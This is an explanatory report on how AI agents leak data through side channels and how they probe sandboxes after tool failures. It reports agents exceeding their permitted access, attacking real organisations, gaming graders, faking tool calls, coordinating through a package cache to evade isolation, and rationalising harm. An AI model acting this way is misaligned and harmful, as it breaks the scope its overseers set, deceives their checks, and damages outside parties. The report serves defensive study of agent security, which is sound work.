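An agent that reads email or company records can leak private data through its own behavior. The best-known attempts to protect such data deal mainly with prompt injection. One is CaMeL, a 2025 Google DeepMind design that separates planning from untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model, which has no tools, reads untrusted content such as emails and extracts the values the plan needs. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and permitted readers. Before every tool call, the software checks these labels against a policy. A malicious email can therefore corrupt a value, but it can't give the planning model new instructions.

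The labels show which data goes into a tool call, but private data can also determine whether the call happens. Suppose an agent is meant to read a company's draft accounts and then open a supplier's public web page. If the accounts show a loss, a faulty calculation crashes the program before it opens the page. The request for the page contains nothing private, so the policy allows it. A supplier who knows the plan can check the website's log and, if the visit is missing, infer that the company has probably made a loss. This reveals one bit of information, which may be wrong because a network fault would also prevent the visit.

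*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) lists crashes, timing and loops as three side channels that the design leaves open. If a program makes one outside request for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the requests learns the whole number from a single run. A crash reveals only one bit per run, but the bits can add up over repeated runs, and an attacker may be able to cause crashes deliberately.

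To prevent leaks through crashes, Tallam and Miller recommend that a failed step return an ordinary result marked as an error. They also recommend that the program then take the same steps, and the same amount of time, as it would after a success. To prevent leaks through loops, they suggest limiting the number of repetitions, combining the requests into one, or using a stricter mode that blocks certain calls or asks the user first. They work for a security company, SentinelAI, and did not test these side-channel remedies.

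The remedies also conflict with some useful tasks. A user who says "book a hotel if my flight is cancelled" wants the agent's visible actions to depend on a private email. An agent that behaved the same way whether or not the flight was cancelled could not do this task. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls such tasks data dependent, because no single series of tool calls is right for all possible data.

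Microsoft's FIDES labels data and checks policies before an agent takes important actions. It is designed on the assumption that outsiders may be able to observe tool calls and their effects, since even a web search can change a site's visitor statistics. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests. But its guarantee for private data, called "explicit secrecy", covers only data that the program copies into an output, not what an outsider can infer from the program's choice of steps. FIDES can therefore stop an agent from mailing draft accounts to a stranger, but if the agent skips a website visit because the accounts show a loss, an outsider who notices the missing visit could still infer the loss.

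### Private data in visible outputs

An agent can reveal far more than one bit if outsiders see its tool calls or their results. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, measured this in simplified laboratory systems with five commercial models. They sent each system 30 requests designed to extract private data, and repeated the experiment five times. The ranges below cover the five models:

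| Where the private data appeared | Attempts that leaked something | Attempts that leaked everything the system had selected |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs based on stored memories | 100% | 100% |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Arguments of tool calls | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Tool results repeated to the attacker | 37–100% | 36–100% |

When the researchers kept the tool tasks but removed the explicit attempts to extract data, at most 7% of attempts leaked anything. Ordinary use therefore rarely caused leaks, and the high figures show what an attacker might obtain.

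Counting exact copies missed some leaks. In a manual check of 200 outputs, 12 disclosed the meaning of a private item without copying it exactly. Retrieving more documents did not always make complete leaks more common. With four documents per request instead of the usual two, one model leaked something every time but disclosed all four in only about 6% of attempts.

The document and tool systems each held only five private items, so the percentages are not estimates of how often deployed agents leak. The experiment did not test errors or delays, but it is still relevant to them because an error message that quotes a tool's input or output can expose the same data as an ordinary reply. An operator should probably stop error messages from exposing this data before working on one-bit leaks from crashes.

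### How refusals reveal the rules

A detailed refusal reveals where a rule's limit is. Suppose an agent may make payments up to a secret limit, which is a whole number of euros from 1 to 1,000. If the agent replies only "refused", an outsider can find the limit in at most ten attempts by halving the range each time. If it replies "payments above €250 need approval", the outsider learns the limit from a single refusal. The longer search is also easier to notice, since every attempt within the limit makes a real payment.

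A refusal can reveal private data as well as the rule behind it. CaMeL's policies return a decision and a reason, and some decisions depend on who may read a document. An outsider who can ask the agent to send the document to various people, and see which requests it refuses, can learn who isn't allowed to read it. Leaving out the reason would not help much, because the refusal alone reveals this.

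Explaining a refusal helps the agent, though, because otherwise it would have to guess what to change. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL with a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. One of their example rules requires approval from the incident response team before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker finds a series of steps that would violate the rule and describes the problem to the planning model, which then tries to repair the plan.

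Outsiders don't see this explanation unless the model repeats it to the user, so the system can give the planner a detailed reason without giving outsiders a detailed refusal. Checking the plan before it runs also removes some outside signals, because a plan that fails the check makes no tool calls and a website's operator can't learn anything from where it stopped. However, rules that depend on actual values, such as a document's list of readers, can only be checked when the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues tested whether their checks enforced the rules, not how much an outsider could learn from the refusals.

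*Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that error text returned to a planning model can carry injected instructions, since tool results are the usual route for such attacks and some defenses don't fully isolate them.

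## Do AI agents explore their surroundings when tools fail?

AI agents have explored their surroundings after tool failures in several documented cases, and some explored much more than they needed to find the fault. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, which found in 2026 that its agents probed especially often when their tools or internet access were missing or faulty, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. It is hard to say how common this is, because researchers have mostly counted the agents that probed and rarely those that hit the same failure and stopped.

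### A test container that did not start

An early case, from 2024, involved o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. The model was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise in which the player must find a piece of text, called the flag, in deliberately vulnerable software. The software should have been running in a container, an isolated environment for a program and its files, but a bug in the test system kept the container from starting.

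According to OpenAI's (2024) safety report on the o1 models, o1-preview could not connect to the challenge's container and suspected a fault in the network's name lookup. It scanned the test network for the container and instead found a service for managing containers on the host machine. A configuration mistake had left this service exposed. The model used it to identify the broken container and briefly tried to work out why the container would not start. When it couldn't fix the container, it used the service to obtain the flag without solving the challenge.

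The model's first guess was wrong, since the container had never started, but the search it led to still uncovered a part of the test system that nobody had told the model about. This took little hacking skill. A version of o1-preview with about the same ability, given 12 attempts at each challenge, solved 7.3% of professional-level challenges and no university-level ones. OpenAI said that its test system did not rely on container isolation for security and had remained secure. It presented the case as one noteworthy example from more than a hundred challenges, which is not enough to calculate a rate.

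### Unreachable files in May 2026

The largest known case ended in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. It began two months earlier, when agents could not open some files.

OpenAI's research sandboxes got their software from an internal package service built on Artifactory. The service supplied copies of public packages, so agents could install what they needed without contacting outside websites. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how agents came to use the service for other things.

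On May 8 an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files linked from Google Drive. It could not open them because it had no internet access, though OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent reasoned for a long time about other ways to get the files, then tried to make the package service, one of the few tools it could reach, fetch material from outside. The attempt failed but left a stray file on the service.

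Four days later, an agent in another training run could not reach a protein database file. It inferred that an agent in a different environment might have the file and that the package service could carry a message, so it left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, a third agent, which could reach the web through a controlled cache, needed the same file. After several searches failed, it guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and looked there.

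Other agents examining the package service began to find such notes and add their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents used a shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing packages. By May 26, some agents had also obtained internet access that OpenAI had not intended them to have.

The failures revealed very little in these cases. "This file is unreachable" is one of two possible replies and reveals almost nothing about the network. The agents learned about the hidden infrastructure, including the presence of other agents, from the searches they ran in response to the failures. Removing every revealing detail from the error messages would therefore prevent only some of this discovery, because even a bare "failed" can prompt an agent to search.

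### What the package cache revealed

In July OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks that each ask an agent to show that it can exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Three investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw did not allow the attack that the task demanded.

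Some of these agents looked for another way to get a passing score and examined the package service. The service cached packages that agents had requested and did not separate users' activity, so an agent could see requests from other sandboxes. One agent correctly inferred that others were using the service, noting in its reasoning that the cache held paths other users had fetched and that this was important.

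Customers of AI services faced a similar risk when they shared a prompt cache, but here the agents could read the entries directly, without measuring response times. The agents' cache was a storage channel in Lampson's sense. It worked in both directions, so agents that had discovered each other by accident could then exchange messages using only the permission needed to install a package.

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents reached some of the company's production systems and copied private code. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

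The 1,200 agents that used the board were a small share of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, no more than 6% if that means at least 20,000. They were also not independent cases, because agents that came across the board received information, requests and encouragement from others. Of 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. The total therefore depends heavily on how fast one discovery spread, and it is a poor guide to how many agents would have searched so widely alone. Behavior also varied by model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single unreleased research model that was unusually persistent.

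Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to use AI agents to read much of the material. They found mistakes in the agents' analysis and expect others remain. The agents doing the analysis also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The basic counts are probably more reliable than the accounts of what individual agents were thinking.

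### How training rewarded probing

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of training and test runs, including the models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). It found that during training, the models involved in the attack had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environments, particularly when the tools or internet access they expected were unavailable or not working.

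In one example, an agent was asked to publish a post on a local copy of a social media site and give it a particular update time. Its interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment broadly, discovered that its browser had far more privileges than the task required, and used them to change the time. The result met the task's requirements, so the agent received a reward.

Reinforcement learning can train a model to explore when a tool fails. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. A common method credits each attempt with its score minus the average score of its group. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task with a broken tool. In 15 of them it reports the fault and scores 0, and in one it explores the sandbox, finds another way to do the task and scores 1. The average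 is 1/16, or about 0.06, so the exploring attempt gets a credit of about +0.94 and each honest report gets about −0.06. Training then makes exploration more likely and honest reports slightly less likely.

If the tool works and all 16 attempts succeed in the intended way, every attempt gets zero credit, so training does not reward exploration. Broken tasks can therefore have a disproportionate influence, because their only successful attempts may be ones in which the agent left the intended path. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. When a fault in the environment produces a score of zero, training treats it as a real result. Such faults follow some kinds of behaviour more often than others, so they bias what the model learns instead of just adding noise. Popular training methods also give the same credit to every step of an attempt, so a successful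 agent gets credit for useless probing along the way.

Broken tasks are common. Zarov and colleagues at General Reasoning fixed incorrect grading or broken tasks in 34 of their training environments. In one collection, 982 tasks lacked a program they needed. OpenAI says that at its scale, unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration mistakes make it hard to ensure that an agent can solve every problem as intended.

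OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing became more frequent over part of one training run that contributed to the research model, as the reward explanation predicts. But this is a single run, and a model may also probe more because it has learned to work for longer, or seem to probe more because it writes its plans more clearly. A second run in which probing never earned a reward would be a much better test.

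A model's behavior depends on its instructions as well as its training. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave models the harness and instructions from its commercial coding product. This could reduce their tendency to compromise out-of-bounds infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI measured actual compromise, so milder kinds of exploration may not have fallen as much.

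### Did the impossible tasks cause the exploration?

Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one: (0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47. OpenAI concluded that the difficult tasks were a significant factor in leading agents to probe their sandboxes.

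The correlation is very strong, but hard tasks also take longer. An agent stops working when it solves its task, so one with an impossible task may continue until its budget runs out, which took days for some agents. OpenAI also found that the longer agents were allowed to work, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and eventually join the board.

Agents on impossible tasks can be much more likely to explore than agents on solvable ones simply because they run for longer. Suppose every agent has a 1% chance per hour of starting to explore, whether or not its task is solvable. If solvable tasks take one hour and impossible ones run for 48 hours, 1% of agents on solvable tasks will explore, compared with 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or about 38%, of agents on impossible ones.

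Even so, the impossible task would be a cause in this example, because it kept the agents working. The benchmark's designers fixed the tasks before any agent started, so a long run is partly a consequence of a hard task. It is unclear whether impossible tasks lead to exploration only by prolonging the work or also by making agents give up on the intended method. If only time matters, a shorter limit should prevent most of the probing. But if agents change their approach once they believe the intended method can't work, some will start exploring well before any reasonable limit.

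Another weakness of the 93% figure is that it only covers what agents discussed. Agents had an obvious reason to ask for help with tasks they couldn't solve, but an agent that explored its sandbox and then solved its task might never have posted. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied don't solve this problem, because OpenAI selected them mainly by searching for agents that had used the board. The transcripts also include no comparison group of agents that faced impossible tasks and stayed within bounds.

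The number of unsolved tasks also doesn't match the estimated number of impossible ones. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's designers estimate that agents can't exploit 30–40% of the programs through the intended flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, at least 70 more than the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high or models had solved some of these tasks by unintended means.

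The agents' reasoning is more direct evidence of cause. Wijk and colleagues concluded from it that an impossible task drives an agent to explore widely. The order of events in the cases from May also supports this, because the agents failed to reach a file, considered other ways to get it, and only then turned to the package service. It is reasonable to conclude that failures prompted these searches, but how much a failure raises the chance of a search is still unknown. To measure that, researchers would have to assign working and broken tools at random, give both groups the same amount of time, and compare the number of probes per hour. The experiment by Jha and colleagues with harmless errors comes closer to this design than the incident does, because they introduced the errors deliberately.

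### Counts from other tests

Avalon-M1 is a team of up to nine agents that all run on the same model. Zarov and colleagues trained it in 147 environments, each with its own tasks, tools and grader. They audited the training every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. In each audit, they searched the tool calls and results for suspicious patterns, examined the work behind the highest scores, and confirmed every finding in the original logs.

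The researchers found agents probing the platform in 25 of the 147 environments (17%). In one environment, a capture-the-flag exercise, agents did so in 23 of 146 sessions (16%). The agents could see the names of some internal services, but the researchers found no case in which an agent obtained a password or other credential. Several kinds of probe interfered with the sandbox's own processes and ended the agent's session.

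The researchers did not report what had failed before these probes, if anything had. Capture-the-flag exercises ask agents to look for weaknesses, so 16% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary work. The 17% is a share of environments, and a single session is enough for an environment to be counted, even if thousands of sessions have used it.

Another of their findings is closer to a response to failure. In one coding environment, agents had been able to find the solutions in a project's version history. After the researchers removed those solutions, agents in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit fetched solutions from the internet instead. The grader gave those sessions an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

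*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a test in which agents must rebuild an application by using a running copy of it, usually without access to its code. The researchers counted four kinds of operation: trying to reach the external network, trying to read protected files, inspecting the installed application, and trying to gain extra privileges. GLM-5.3 had the highest average in all four. It made 1.57 times as many network attempts per run as the next model and nearly twice as many attempts on protected files. GPT-6 Astra came second for network attempts but last for protected files, so a single score for probing would hide how the models differ.

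The researchers counted every attempt, whether it succeeded, failed or was blocked, and drew no conclusions about intent, so the counts are hard to interpret. Retrying one blocked download 20 times counts as 20 attempts, while successfully reading one protected file counts as one. GLM-5.3 also took the most turns on four of the five kinds of computer tested, which gave it more opportunities to make attempts. It could not process images, although the test depends largely on looking at screens. It may have turned to files and programs because it could not view screens as other models did, but the researchers did not test this.

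In one run from the same project, an agent had to recreate a file manager. When it tried to read the original program, the system refused permission. The code stayed protected, but the agent used information about running processes to infer which software toolkit the program was built with. It got no further and gained little from what it had learned. Its version passed 3.6% of the behaviour tests and 6.3% of the visual tests.

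In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions, rather than a fault in the network, led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the permitted scope. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions, across 10 of the 122 runs (8%), in which agents used their internet access to target real people and organisations. The attempts that could have done the most harm failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world damage.

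The 19 actions occurred in 10 runs, but most belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the number of runs is more informative than the number of actions. The rate also differed by model, with such actions occurring in nine of the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). AISI had deliberately provided internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work, so neither percentage applies to ordinary use.

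AISI says that near-impossible tasks probably push models towards more "creative" and transgressive methods. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour. According to DHInsights, AISI cannot yet confirm that they made it more common. The 10 runs can't settle this unless we also know how many of the other 112 had the faulty instructions. AISI is now scanning about 40,000 earlier runs for similar behaviour, which should give a better idea of how often it occurs.

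AISI also notes that agents often explore a test environment to see what they can reach, and that none of the agents in this exercise tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which a sandboxed agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment examined what an agent could find out, so it is not evidence that tool failures prompt agents to explore.

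In November 2026 OpenAI reported a further case, which involved a failed web proxy.

### Troubleshooting or misconduct?

In 2024, OpenAI called o1-preview's behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expected from its models. It also saw "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking" in the behaviour, because the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as money, computing power or access.

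The two descriptions fit different parts of the episode. A system administrator who couldn't connect to a machine would also check the network, list the containers and find out why one had not started. But the administrator would be trying to get the container running, whereas the model stopped trying to repair the exercise and took the answer. The early steps would have been useful in almost any job, so a monitor that raised an alarm at the first network scan would also stop much legitimate repair work.

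Such cases depend partly on the agent's instructions. In ExploitGym, agents had instructions to use only one specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway, partly because they wanted to help the other agents. Joining the attack went well beyond troubleshooting, whereas the agent that left a note asking for a missing file did roughly what an employee might do, with a login it was allowed to use.

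The instructions in the AISI exercise were less complete. According to OpenAI (2026), they listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how agents were allowed to use the internet. This omission might excuse an agent that downloaded the wrong tool, but it hardly excuses the agent that invented identities to deceive a real person, which AISI describes as the most serious case.

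An agent that tries to get around a block, as the first agent did in May, is harder to judge. Finding another way to fetch the file is a repair if the connection failed because of a fault, but it breaks a rule if the connection was forbidden. The agent may not know which is the case, as in the tests by Davidovich and colleagues. An agent can also be wrong about what is part of a test. In a separate exercise run by the security company Irregular, a model that had been told it had no internet access attacked a real website that it took for part of the simulation. Such a mistake makes the agent less culpable, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the website's owner.

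None of the investigators concluded that the agents wanted access for its own sake. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that o1-preview was pursuing the goal it had been given, AISI says its agents acted to complete their task, and Wijk and colleagues attribute the Hugging Face attack mainly to a wish to learn about the scoring. These conclusions are some evidence against that more alarming interpretation. But access is useful for many tasks, so training that rewards agents for gaining it in one task may encourage them to seek it in others.

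A grader that checks only the final result rewards permitted repairs and forbidden shortcuts equally. Rewarding only the intended method would avoid this, but it would discourage agents from finding better methods that nobody had thought of. OpenAI acknowledges that people often want an intelligent agent to take shortcuts, and that this makes it difficult to draw the boundary between permitted and forbidden ones during training.

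## How accurate are the conclusions agents draw from failures?

Agents often draw wrong conclusions from failures, especially about things they can't check. In the Hugging Face incident, agents correctly worked out how the test generated its flags, and one confirmed this by checking it against a real flag it had captured. They were wrong about how OpenAI would grade them, and couldn't correct this because each agent stopped running when it submitted its answer.

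### Why one timeout settles little

Suppose an agent has to write a stock report, and its connection to the company's database times out. Common causes of a timeout include an overloaded database, a firewall discarding the traffic, a machine that is off, and a wrong address. The agent then opens a status page it is allowed to read and sees that a long queue of requests was waiting for the database when the connection timed out.

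Bayes' rule, which also gave the probabilities in the example of the library's web page, tells the agent how far to change its mind. The starting figures here are invented:

| Cause | Probability at first | Chance of a timeout | Probability after the timeout | Chance of a long queue | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded database | 30% | 60% | 23% | 95% | 95% |
| Firewall | 30% | 90% | 34% | 2% | 3% |
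| Machine switched off | 20% | 90% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong address | 20% | 80% | 20% | 2% | 2% |

For the firewall, multiplying the starting probability by the chance of a timeout gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The products for all four causes add up to 0.79, so the firewall's new probability is 0.27 / 0.79, or 34%. The timeout barely helps distinguish the causes, because it is at most 1.5 times as likely under one as under another. The queue is 47.5 times as likely if the database is overloaded as if a firewall is discarding the traffic. The odds between these two causes start even, move to 1.5 to 1 in favour of the firewall after the timeout, and end at about 32 to 1 in favour of overload after the queue is taken into account.

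The calculation compares only the causes the agent has thought of. If the real cause is something else, such as an administrator having just withdrawn the agent's access, the agent can become very confident in a wrong answer.

One agent in the Hugging Face incident seems to have mistaken a lockout for an overloaded service. On July 13, while Hugging Face was locking the agents out, the agent found that it had lost its permissions and that a service it had been using now returned error 503, which web servers use for temporary overload or maintenance. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent thought the service was probably overwhelmed, though it allowed for other causes, and decided to wait until the service recovered. Another agent received error 401 and correctly told the others that the credential no longer worked.

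### A transcript check that did not exist

The agents' most consequential mistake came from reading the paper that describes ExploitGym. They concluded from it that a model would read their transcripts to check that they had captured the flag through the intended flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had already worked out.

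The agents put enormous effort into deceiving a check that did not exist. Those that had seen their flag too early called themselves "poisoned", and some sacrificed their own runs in risky experiments to help the others. Many looked for ways to falsify the record of what they had done. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain faked tool calls, all apparently small tests.

The belief probably also contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, because agents that knew a bare flag was enough would have had much less reason to look for the grader's code on another company's servers. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labeled 97 as seeking the grader's code, information about it or direct access to it. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, but the labels fit the rest of their account.

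The mistake lasted for days because the agents had almost no way to discover it. The grader ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down. Some agents left programs behind to tell the others about the grader, but the most successful attempt the investigators could trace revealed only the beginning of the command that started the grader.

The agents did better with a puzzle that gave them feedback. Their containers sometimes restarted without warning, and they first suspected that the containers had run out of memory. They dropped the idea after other agents reported restarts when little memory was in use. Another agent announced that the restarts followed a schedule and told a team to prepare for the next one. When it did not come as predicted, others quickly rejected the theory. Eventually, to distinguish between several explanations, an agent set up regular automatic messages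 that would stop when its container restarted. Wijk and colleagues think this revealed a minor detail of how the restarts worked, but they did not have time to confirm it.

An agent may also act on an idea that it considers unlikely. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems also served the programs that the agents had to attack in the test, which would have let the agents replace those programs with easier versions. The coordinator told others to look for a connection, even though its own message said that the two were probably separate. They found none, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest, although its transcript ended soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. The investigators could not determine why any agent had suspected a link. An agent with an impossible task and plenty of time may consider even a 2% chance of a general solution worth a search,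 so better-calibrated beliefs would not necessarily have prevented this search.

### Invented paths and unworkable ideas

Coding assistants sometimes act on beliefs about a computer that have no basis. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) classified 547 safety failures that users of coding tools had reported on GitHub. They classed only one as "environment hallucination". In that case, an agent kept inventing the path to a user's home directory and tried to work with files that didn't exist. Ten other reports involved made-up functions or attributes in real software libraries, and in one of these the agent also queried database tables that didn't exist.

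Outdated or forgotten information was much more common, with 89 reports. One agent relied on eight-day-old documentation and tried to overwrite a working production system with redundant code. In 86 reports, agents claimed without evidence to have done or investigated something, and in 53 they fabricated evidence, such as terminal logs. A report could fall into several categories.

These counts don't show how often each mistake happens, because people mainly report problems that caused them harm. An invented path usually produces a "not found" error, which may lead the agent to correct itself before anyone notices. An outdated belief about a real system can be more dangerous because the commands based on it work.

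Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how many plausible ideas about a system fail when checked in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro suggest side channels through which an ordinary iPhone app might infer what the phone's user was doing. Their system checked each suggestion against Apple's documentation and the limits on ordinary apps, then measured whether the signal could identify the user's activity at least twice as accurately as random guessing.

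| Result | Suggestions |
|---|---|
| Passed all the checks | 39 |
| Did not distinguish activities well enough | 30 |
| Impossible for an app running in the background | 7 |
| Impossible under the phone's sandbox rules | 3 |
| Repeated an earlier suggestion | 1 |
| Total | 80 |

The model was told to suggest only channels that would work in the background, but seven of its suggestions did not. Weak signals were a bigger problem than impossible ones, and reading the documentation more carefully would probably not have exposed most of the weak ones. The process also influenced the 49% success rate, because the model started with examples from earlier research, received feedback on its failures, and continued until fewer than 20% of a batch passed.

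Thirty-nine previously unreported channels survived the test, which is not reassuring for defenders. Xu and colleagues reported the channels to Apple in January 2026. A model that is wrong half the time can still learn a great deal about a system if it can reliably discard its wrong guesses. An agent reading errors inside a sandbox often has no reliable way to check its guesses, or can check them only by interacting with a system it should leave alone.

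### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

Some of the most serious mistakes were about whether a system was real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found in a review of 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In a later, fuller assessment, Anthropic added a fourth case and revised some of its first conclusions.

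In one case, the test system automatically shut down a target machine after 24 hours, while an unreleased research model was still attacking it. The model searched for the target and reached the public internet. It then used about 50,000 tokens of reasoning and a series of tests to work out whether this internet was real. It found genuine security certificates, but also a reply that seemed too fast and a well-known storage site that seemed to be missing. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets, and broke into them.

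The model reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays, so the original result was not just bad luck. Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence separately to another instance of the model, which judged that 66% of the pieces pointed to the real internet. The model had interpreted only 31% that way during the original run.

The gap was much larger for Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where fifteen outside systems ran it. In its reasoning, the model treated 1% of what it saw as signs of the real internet, whereas separate instances judged 79% of the same material to come from real systems. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the organisations that had issued the security certificates,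 which were genuine, and partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was correct.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the separate instances had to give a judgement, while Mythos 5 often didn't mention the question. The separate instances also hadn't seen the false statement that there was no internet access. That statement gave Mythos 5 good reason to expect a simulation. It should have affected how much evidence the model needed to change its mind, but not whether each piece of evidence counted for or against a simulation.

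No observation can distinguish a perfect replica of the internet from the real one, so an agent can only judge by how likely each was to begin with. It is far more likely that someone forgot to block a connection than that someone copied the whole internet for a security exercise.

### Honest mistakes and excuses

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. The later assessment says that the company should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. When Anthropic interrupted replays to ask Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm, the model admitted the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the question described the answer as a private note. Tools for examining its internal activity found weak signs of doubts it had not written down. Some of its apparent errors may therefore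 have been excuses for continuing.

Better evidence should correct an honest mistake but may not stop an agent that is looking for a reason to go on. In one experiment, Anthropic edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, to make the surroundings look more real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

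The research model also seems to have made its mistake partly because it was trying to finish the task. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model report a broken environment and leave without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of these exercises. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But whenever the models acted harmfully, they had described at least part of the situation as fake. This time they were right, so the test can't show how often they would recognise the real internet.

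### Do mistakes make agents less dangerous?

Wrong conclusions limit what agents can achieve. The agents on the message board spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist, and the agent that mistook a lockout for an overloaded server just waited. So an operator might hope that vague errors and a confusing network will keep agents from doing much harm.

This works only if a confused agent stops or waits. The research model kept going after its target vanished, and its mistaken picture of the infrastructure led it into strangers' systems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did the same after a different failure. It accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable. It correctly recognised that it could no longer finish and tried to end the exercise, but the command for this was broken. After trying other permitted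 ways to reach the target, it broke into an outside organisation's machine, which it mistook for part of the exercise. It considered that the machine might belong to someone unrelated in only 1% of its reasoning steps.

More accurate beliefs would probably have prevented much of the harm to outsiders in these cases, though not all of the misconduct. If the agents in the OpenAI test had known that nobody would check their transcripts, many would probably have submitted their flags and received marks they had not earned.

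An agent can identify a system correctly and still be wrong about whether it may attack it. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise, and it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. Anthropic replayed the moment of discovery with a registration record showing that the business was years old, and the model still took some action on the company's site in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% without it. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read from the site. An explicit prohibition in the model's instructions reduced it to zero.

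## What should a failed tool tell an agent?

A failed tool should tell an agent what it may do next, while the details of the failure go to the operator's log. The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much agents probe after differently worded errors. In Anthropic's replays of the Claude Opus 4.7 attack, however, an explicit prohibition worked far better than evidence that the company was real, which suggests that the kind of information matters.

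### Security rules and tool guides disagree

Revision 5 (2020) of SP 800-53, the US standards agency NIST's catalogue of security controls, includes a rule on error messages called SI-11. Messages must provide "information necessary for corrective actions without revealing information that could be exploited", according to Open Security Architecture's *SI-11 Error Handling*, which reproduces the rule. Exploitable information includes stack traces, implementation details, and passwords that people have typed into the username box by mistake. MITRE's CWE-209 also covers error messages that reveal sensitive information. Under SI-11, organisations must also decide which people or roles may see error messages. In the version for FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, these roles include the system's security officer or someone in a similar position, according to Cloudaware's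 *SI-11 Error Handling (M)(H)*.

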